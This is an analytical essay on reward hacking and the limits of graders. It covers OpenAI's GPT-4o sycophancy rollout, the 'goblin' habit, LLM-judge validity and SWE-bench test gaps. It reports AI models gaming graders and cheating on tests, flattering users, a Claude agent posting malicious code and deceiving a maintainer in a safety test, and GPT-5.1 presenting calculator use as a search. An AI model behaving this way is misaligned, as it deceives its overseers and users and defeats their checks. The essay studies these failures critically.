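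Evidence from inside a network can help answer that question. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the representation helped the model score well, whatever its written reasoning contained.

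### Wider effects of reward hacking

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also misbehave on other tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on reward hacking in the kind of training the company uses for its products. Højmark and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that training on overt reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those used in training. They attribute this to the models coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Wang and colleagues propose a similar process in their survey and say that the resulting misbehaviour can survive later safety training.

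Højmark and colleagues' experiments fit that explanation. They compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a version of it trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original model's behaviour shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, and the trained version's shifted 86.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the Anthropic paper's tests on o3 and found no misaligned behaviour. Successful reward hacking, the supposed cause of the misalignment in Anthropic's paper, was very rare in the part of o3's training they studied, so the two results don't contradict each other. The o3 result does suggest that a model can start reasoning about its grader without the wider misbehaviour.

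Anthropic and others have found a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions so that the rewarded behaviour conflicts less with them. Its partial success gives some support to the explanation that cheating spreads because it teaches a model to put approval above its instructions. If so, cheating should spread less when the instructions permit it. Højmark and colleagues note that undesirable effects can still occur.

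### Does reward become the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not inherently produce systems that pursue reward. Turner's example is an agent that receives reward for eating pizza. The algorithm uses the reward, a number, to adjust the network after it has acted. The adjustment strengthens whatever computations led to the action, so if those were computations for finding pizza, the result is an agent that finds pizza. A "reward optimizer" would instead reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. On this view, a policy normally learns to pursue features of its task, such as pizza, and comes to pursue reward only if something in it already pursued reward and succeeded.

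Critics reply that the argument covers too few systems. Turner later specified that it concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of having it plan with a model of the world. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A planner that predicts the reward of each option and picks the highest aims at reward, or at least at its own prediction of it. But the methods used in RLHF are mostly model-free policy gradient methods.

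A more damaging objection is that language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner had argued that a system would learn about reward too late in training for reward to become its main goal, but has withdrawn that argument for this reason. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that both reliably prefers reward to finishing its task and tries to influence the reward signal.

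The model's behavior in the o3 experiment comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty and an OpenAI leadership that wants the task finished, the late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time, giving up the task its developers supposedly wanted done. Still, a general tendency to be honest could explain some of those choices, and the experiment did not test whether the model would interfere with its reward.

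Pleasing a grader is also different from maximising a number. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) suggests that current models probably try to please the grader without an ulterior motive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are less sure that researchers can tell whether this is true. Turner's account of how reward works is therefore still sound, but it gives developers little assurance that a language model won't learn to aim at its grader.

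*Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". It explains his concern as models learning to game their grading. Christiano's example was a safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and deceived the person responsible for the software. This was serious misconduct, but it doesn't show that the agent was aiming at a grader, because a model that had only learned to finish tasks by any means might have done the same.

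*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That forecast covers AI development as a whole, so it doesn't support any particular account of what models learn. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help only for the next few generations of models. This would make sense if models aim at their graders, because a better grader brings the rewarded behaviour closer to the target but leaves the model aiming at the grader.

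Cheating may already be declining. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This could be because the models have come to serve their users, or because they still seek reward and their graders have become better at penalising cheating. To find out which, researchers would have to change what the models believe about their graders, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether the cheating returns.

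## Two cases in which a developer's checks failed

A developer can still catch bad behaviour by testing the finished model before release, whatever the model has learned to aim at. OpenAI has described two faults that its tests did not stop from reaching users. An update in April 2025 caused ChatGPT to flatter people, and from November 2025 the company's models mentioned goblins and other creatures increasingly often.

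### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update combined many adjustments that staff had tested separately. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored the model's answers on criteria such as whether they were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The model's behaviour depended on which signals OpenAI chose and how it weighted them.

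The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

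Changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If OpenAI adds one new signal with 20 percent of the total weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If it adds both, each with 20 percent, the candid answer trails by 0.2 points, and training begins to favour flattery.

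Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff talked with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on live users. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product.

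The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it.

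The evidence against the update came from the vibe checks, where some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but the company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy that might have confirmed or dispelled the testers' doubts. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

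OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on testers' subjective impressions, when the evaluations and A/B results were positive. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

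The rollback did not remove the fault entirely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a version from late March, one of the versions its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just described as too sycophantic. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Ratings against impressions

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had used the same kind of thumbs rating as a training reward. If users tend to rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and the next round of ratings improves. The first diagnostic in Sahoo and Shenk's legal study failed for a similar reason.

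Flattery could plausibly also raise the rate at which users returned, which was a separate measure. An OpenAI spokesperson defended that measure to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that heavy use did harm, because unhappy people may talk to chatbots more, but it makes frequent use poor evidence of benefit.

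The testers' impressions were also a proxy, since the testers were employees rather than ordinary users and judged partly by taste. Some worried more about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. The A/B test was closer to the target in one respect, because it recorded users' reactions. But the testers knew the Model Spec well and could compare the model's behaviour with it, whereas a thumbs-up records only that a user liked an answer. They could also notice a fault that nobody had yet defined.

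Hindsight makes the testers' warning look more decisive than it was. The weight it deserved depended on how often testers objected to updates that turned out well, and OpenAI's account doesn't include that figure. If 2 of 20 updates had a serious fault, and testers objected to both of these and to 6 of the 18 sound ones, an objection would mean a 25 percent chance of a serious fault. Even at those odds, a short delay might be worthwhile for a product with 500 million weekly users, the figure given in OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

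Before deciding whether to launch, OpenAI staff could have asked the testers for examples, then compared how the old and new versions answered people who wanted praise for a bad idea. They could have thought of this test at the time, because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI considered evidence from both sides and trusted the quantitative evidence. This could happen without surrogation, in which someone at the company would have mistaken the ratings for the goal. OpenAI's procedures also favoured that outcome. It used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches, and it reviewed general behaviour less formally than established safety risks.

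### The creature words

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slower failure. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began investigating its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52 percent.

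OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. A 175 percent rise made the word almost three times as common, but a rare word can triple in frequency and still be rare, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rate. The habit hardly harmed users, but it was worth explaining even then because it was a sign that training had rewarded something unintended.

In March 2026 the company launched GPT-5.4, and both users and staff noticed a larger increase. A second analysis traced much of it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The remaining third of the mentions came from conversations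 without the Nerdy instructions and still needed an explanation.

The instructions explained only part of the habit, so staff looked for a cause in training. Using Codex, they compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written during reinforcement learning with its other answers to the same task. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher. This figure does not measure how much higher the scores were.

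The company applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in training with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from one setting to the other, and describes a loop that could reinforce it:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers happen to mention goblins.
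2. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
3. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for a model to imitate.
4. The model that imitates them becomes more likely to mention goblins, whether or not anything still rewards the word.

Staff found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the imitation data for the next model, GPT-5.5. They also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", whereas most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The evidence for the loop is good but indirect, because OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward or the reused answers.

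OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction there. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction as forbidding talk of such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. An instruction like this can suppress a habit in one product, but it doesn't remove the habit from the model.

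### Why the same remedy would not fix both

Sycophancy is often visible in a single conversation, so a few testers could sense it before the launch. OpenAI had relevant evidence in April 2025 but gave it too little weight. A rule giving testers more influence over the launch decision might have been enough to prevent the failure.

Such a rule would have done little about the goblins. OpenAI writes that one goblin in an answer could be "harmless, even charming", and the fault appears only when someone counts the word across many answers. If one answer in 1,000 contained the word, a tester who read 200 answers would have only an 18 percent chance of seeing it, and would have no reason to object if they did. OpenAI's evaluations and training metrics did not reveal the habit because none of them measured it. The company counted the words only because a researcher happened to notice them.

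The rewards also had different flaws. The thumbs ratings carried information about quality but also favoured agreement, and they did damage once they had enough weight relative to the primary signal. The Nerdy reward had a small inaccuracy that would have been trivial in a test of individual answers, but training amplified it and reusing the answers passed it on. A harmful habit that was just as hard to see in a single answer could have spread in the same way if a reward had slightly favoured it.

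### Do behaviour faults now block launches?

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like ...". It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some interested users try models early and publish the known limitations of each update.

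OpenAI kept the promise about evaluations within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model it released that August, includes a sycophancy score, where lower is better. The score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

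However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. This is a reasonable way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes a good score weaker evidence that sycophancy fell, as happened with the thumbs ratings. The A/B figures are more reassuring because they come from a random sample of real answers. They would be stronger evidence if people who had no part in designing the reward had judged that sample.

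OpenAI also knew of a gap in its evaluations of GPT-5. In August, it noted that it was still working on how to measure emotional dependency and mental distress. By October it had built tests for both, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives retrospective results for the mid-August version of ChatGPT's default model. Only 27.3 percent of that model's responses complied with policy in the mental health test and 50.7 percent in the test of emotional reliance. An updated model scored 92.6 and 97.6 percent. OpenAI had chosen cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low figures do not describe ordinary conversations, but they show how much a model can get wrong on a subject that its launch tests leave out. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI said it would add both subjects to its standard tests for future models.

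Later releases show that a worse result does not necessarily stop a launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on the standard tests of mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI released it and said it would investigate further. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as "slightly more misaligned" than GPT-5.4 in several categories when it worked as a coding agent inside the company, though nearly all the misbehaviour was low-severity.

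OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports larger declines. On deliberately difficult prompts, the share of acceptable responses fell from 85.7 to 80.6 percent for sexual content and from 86.7 to 70.3 percent for gore. Both declines were statistically significant. OpenAI launched the model with an additional safeguard against graphic erotic content, and with extra protections against both kinds of content for users it believed to be under 18.

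None of this breaks the promise, which was only to consider behaviour as a reason to block a launch. A safeguard outside the model may also be a sensible response to a fault within it. But without a threshold, such a promise is hard for outsiders to test. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that it used its estimates of behaviour in realistic conversations "primarily as a check" for regressions. If it had seen a more substantial decline in the most safety-relevant categories, it would have investigated further and been more cautious in its assessment, which is a weaker commitment than blocking the launch. The software developer Simon Willison also complained, in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, of "vanishingly little detail" about what OpenAI's internal benchmark measures.

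OpenAI publishes system cards for models that it releases, so a model whose launch was blocked would normally have no card. The clearest sign of a change is in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes new "blocking alignment evaluations" that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because Astra was unusually capable of cyberattacks. These evaluations show that misbehaviour can now delay a model's use inside the company, but not that flattery or an odd personality would delay a public release.

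The commercial pressure that worked against the testers has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has since developed a check that might have caught the goblins and described it in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Staff take recent conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write another. They can then estimate how often the new model will misbehave in ordinary use, and compare the estimate with what happens after release.

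The company studied about 1.3 million conversations and recorded predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before it released GPT-5.4. Across the models it studied, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly tenfold. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

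A retrospective test of the method showed that GPT-5.1 used a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI's ordinary tests had missed this before launch. Staff could have caught the goblin problem by counting words in the old and new answers to the same conversations, where a near tripling in the use of "goblin" would probably have stood out. But someone would still have had to compare word frequencies, or search the answers for changes without deciding beforehand what to look for. In June 2026, OpenAI still used its older tests, which rely on difficult prompts, for system cards and launch decisions, although the simulations had also informed some decisions.

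### Company accounts as evidence

OpenAI wrote both accounts after its users had noticed something wrong. A company is much less likely to publish a post-mortem about a fault that nobody outside it notices, so published post-mortems are not a representative sample of failures. They also cannot show how often the same checks worked.

Explanations of the GPT-4o incident varied at first. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Willison (2025) found this explanation "relatively thin", though he compared OpenAI's longer account that followed to a good report on a service outage. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, one OpenAI model designer blamed a system message with unintended effects, while the head of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the company had not incorporated feedback with "enough nuance". These explanations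 are compatible, but none isolates a cause. OpenAI could do so by retraining the model without the thumbs reward and checking whether the flattery disappears.

The accounts are most credible where they embarrass the company, such as in the admission that it launched despite its testers' doubts. Interviews with employees support that sequence. But OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem in HH. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but then the testers' warning was more specific than "slightly off" suggests. The employees also spoke months later, knowing how the launch had turned out, so messages and test notes from before 24 April 2025 would be better evidence of what the company knew when it decided to launch.

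## When the check is another automatic grader

People can't read 1.3 million replayed conversations, so a developer who wants all of them graded has to use a model. The cost of human grading also pushes developers to use models throughout development. A reward model scores answers during training, an LLM judge checks the reward model's choices, and a stronger model checks the judge. Each comparison produces an agreement rate that looks like evidence about the target, even if nobody has checked any of these models against people's judgments or what happened to users.

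Suppose three graders, with the reward model first and the stronger model last, each choose between the same two answers. Each grader agrees with the next 90 percent of the time, and the stronger model agrees with people 90 percent of the time. If the disagreements at these three links all fall on different cases, the reward model agrees with people on only 70 percent of cases. If they occur independently, it agrees on 75.6 percent, because two disagreements on the same case cancel out. Without the comparison between the stronger model and people, we know only that the reward model agrees with the stronger model at least 80 percent of the time, and its agreement with people could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

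A developer can enter such a chain without noticing, because labels from a model look like any other labels. Kohli (2026) points out in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that the correct answers in several categories of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, came from language models. For factuality, they came from the consensus of GPT-4o and Claude. A developer who tests a judge on those questions is partly measuring its agreement with GPT-4o and Claude, so Kohli used the older RewardBench instead.

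### Gold models in place of people

Researchers who study proxies also check them against another automatic grader, usually on purpose. Gao and colleagues, and later Aouad and colleagues, used a gold reward model in place of human judges. Landesberg and Narayan's Causal Judge Evaluation (2025) corrects a cheap judge's scores with a small number of oracle labels, which came from GPT-5.

A gold model is useful in an experiment because it can score tens of thousands of answers to one prompt and gives the same answer the same score each time. Its scores also define the target within the experiment, so researchers know the "true" value of every answer and can see exactly when the proxy departs from it. They can then study, for example, whether quality peaks and how a larger proxy or more data moves the peak.

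Such an experiment can't show that answers with higher gold scores are better for people. The proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so it tends to inherit the gold model's errors. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy probably will too. Training against the proxy then makes answers longer, and both scores may rise, which would count as an improvement in the experiment, while people like the answers less. For the same reason, the point where the gold score peaks is not an estimate of where human approval would peak.

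Calibration against GPT-5 has the same limit. The corrected scores predict GPT-5's labels, and the correction could work perfectly even if those labels didn't reflect what users want. The statistics don't depend on who supplies the labels, so a developer could use human judgments instead. The developer would then have to find out how many are needed when the labels are noisier.

### Reliability and validity

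A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is reliable but not valid. Researchers have mostly tested LLM judges for reliability, by checking whether a verdict stays the same when the order, length or formatting of the answers changes.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested both properties. They asked judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then edited the claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the surface, such as the order of clauses, and a valid judge should keep its verdict. Invariance is the share of these edits after which the verdict stays the same. Other edits made the claim go further than its evidence, and a valid judge should change its verdict. Sensitivity is the share of these edits after which the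 verdict changes.

Neither invariance nor sensitivity is very informative on its own. A judge that gives every claim the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

Three human annotators, rather than a model, decided which edits changed the meaning. They compared the two versions of each claim without knowing which was the original. For 246 of the 288 edits intended to overstate a claim, at least two annotators agreed that the edit had done so. The researchers dropped two kinds of surface edit, both of which lengthened the sentence, because the annotators disagreed about them so often. One annotator consistently held that describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it.

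Seven models served as judges in four domains. Each gave a grade, and the researchers set the cut-off between verdicts so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90. Invariance averaged 0.945 and sensitivity averaged 0.319. The table gives the results for some of the edits.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing "some" to "all", or similar | Yes | 44.5% |
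| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions of the observation | Yes | 37.9% |
| Adding a word such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Using a more formal style | No | 5.3% |
| Changing the formatting | No | 2.9% |

The judges changed their verdicts nearly six times as often after edits that changed a claim's meaning as after surface edits, but they still missed about two thirds of the meaningful edits. They detected 38.3 percent of the edits that made a claim cover more cases and 26.2 percent of those that made it more confident, and all seven judges were better at detecting the first kind. A policy trained against such a judge could drop its hedges with little reduction in its score.

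Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better. Sensitivity ranged from 9.3 percent for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The cut-off also matters, because a judge may give the edited claim a slightly worse grade without changing its verdict. The study covers only exaggerated claims, so it can't show how well judges notice other problems, such as rudeness or bad medical advice.

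Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found a similar gap with a simpler test. They showed judges 102 pairs of identical answers and 102 pairs in which the benchmark's labels marked one answer as better. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, never preferred either answer in an identical pair. With strict instructions, however, it chose the better answer in only 59 percent of the other pairs, compared with 82 percent under neutral instructions. The researchers counted ties in the second test as failures, so a judge cautious enough to pass the first test may fail the second by declaring too many ties.

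A judge can match some of a benchmark's labels without assessing quality, so agreement with those labels doesn't establish that the judge is valid. Chen and colleagues also trained simple predictors that used only surface features of two answers, such as length and punctuation. On four public benchmarks, these predictors matched between 55 and 67 percent of the labels, where guessing would match 50. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer is correct for 59.7 percent of pairs, apparently because its creators had tried to stop longer answers from winning.

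### When the judge changes and the answers don't

Developers replace their judges as better models appear, and this can change a system's score even if its answers stay the same. Suppose people would prefer a system's answers to a rival's 60 percent of the time. With a judge that identifies the preferred answer 70 percent of the time, whichever system wrote it, the measured win rate will be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54 percent. With a judge that is right 90 percent of the time, it will be 58 percent, so the system will appear to have improved by 4 points.

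In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed and measured how often different judges matched existing labels. They tested two series of models, Qwen3 from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases, on four datasets. Only two of 18 comparisons between one model and the next showed an improvement that survived correction for multiple tests, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46.3 to 61.7 percent.

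Upgrading a judge may improve its accuracy on one dataset but not on another. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, accuracy rose by 21.5 points on LLMBar but fell from 77.9 to 76.9 percent on PandaLM, a broader dataset, a change well within the margin of error. Stronger judges were also less affected by the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7, the newest in its series, still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the two answers.

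The study measured the judges' accuracy, not the scores of the systems they judged, so it doesn't show how much a typical judge upgrade changes a leaderboard. It does undermine the assumption that a newer judge is a better one. A developer can keep results comparable by rescoring old answers with the new judge. But if the two judges disagree about whether a system has improved, rescoring can't show which is closer to people's judgments.

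A judge may change without anyone deciding to replace it, because companies that host open-weight models may run versions compressed to different degrees under the same name. Chen and colleagues therefore fixed the hosting company as well as the model, and recorded which company answered each request.

### The case for automatic graders

Human judgment is a noisy standard, since labelers often disagree and some ratings express no real preference. People also get tired and cost much more per answer than an LLM judge. If the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, using it instead may lose little accuracy and allow a much larger test.

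One audit, *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), comes close to that standard. It tested whether 16 language models would help with research misconduct. For example, a researcher whose training run stopped early might ask a model to invent the final results. The audit included several versions of each request, from obvious to disguised, and a benign version that a model should help with. GPT-5.5 judged whether the model had complied or refused in each of the 21,600 responses.

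Three people independently labeled a sample of 1,000 responses, of which 997 were usable. GPT-5.5 matched the majority of the three on 90.8 percent, while pairs of annotators matched each other on 90.5 to 93.2 percent. (A majority is easier to match than an individual, since it filters out some individual mistakes.) Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.857. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

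so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 36 percent.

That chance level is low partly because benign requests had their own pair of labels, which nobody could confuse with the labels for misconduct. Kappa within each type of request is more informative, and it varied widely. Agreement was 77.7 percent (kappa 0.545) for "Covert" requests and 96.5 percent (kappa 0.910) for "Most Covert" requests.

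Difficulty therefore did not increase steadily with disguise. The Most Covert requests asked for a concrete product, such as a row of a results table, so it may have been easier to tell whether the model had supplied it. Covert requests tended to ask how to present something, which leaves more room for answers that help a little. People found these hard too, and all three annotators agreed on only 77.2 percent of them. A judge's errors on such cases may partly reflect an unclear standard, which hiring more annotators would not fix.

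The audit is good evidence for using GPT-5.5 on this task with this rubric. The researchers also compared the judge with people separately for each type of request, so they could say where to be careful, which the overall agreement rate of 90.8 percent would not have shown.

### Software tests as graders

A developer can run code instead of having a model grade it. Automated tests usually give the same result every time, and a persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result. But they check only what their authors thought to test, which is usually only part of what the person who requested the software wants.

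METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the difference between passing automated tests and being accepted by maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI agent writes a patch for a real problem in open-source software and automated tests decide whether the patch solves it. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three projects, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

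The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR treats the rejections as noise in the maintainers' decisions and divides every approval rate by 68 percent, so a raw rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. After this adjustment, the share of AI patches that maintainers would merge was still about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, compared with 35 points before it. Even allowing for the noise, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

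Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to assess. But maintainers also rejected patches that broke other code or did not fix the original problem. METR also did a small check for the opposite error, and found only one problem out of 27 where the tests had failed a patch that maintainers would accept.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automated checks. These limits affect the findings about AI agents more than the findings about the tests, which passed many patches that the maintainers would have rejected.

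Tests can also fail to match the task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation. Some tests reject correct code because they require details missing from the instructions, while others check so little that incomplete code passes. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points must come from broken tasks.

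The audit was partly automatic. A pipeline of AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers found 249. The two differed most on tests that checked too little, which the engineers identified as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the pipeline in 4.1 percent. Both reviews covered only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so neither could find a fault the filter had missed.

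### When one model is useful evidence about another

A second grader is most useful when its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose two graders choose between two answers and are each right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1 percent of the time, and when they agree, they are right 98.8 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong 6 percent of the time, and when they agree, they are right 93.4 percent of the time, so the second grader adds little to the first one's 90 percent.

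Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the figure of 0.56 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. These judges come from three companies and were 91 to 93 percent accurate on a sample of RewardBench, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

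For a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would carry about as much information:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that a hundred people had each labeled. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of items, almost the same as the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

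People's errors are correlated too, but less so. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three such datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate for people treats the annotators as interchangeable. Some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

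The misconduct audit suggests the same problem. On Covert requests, the two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each matched the human majority about 77 percent of the time. If they departed from the majority independently, they would agree with each other on about 65 percent of those responses. They agreed on 92.4 percent of the much larger set of responses that both had judged. Either they share errors or they share a consistent reading of the rubric that people don't. Either way, the second model's agreement is weak evidence of what people would decide.

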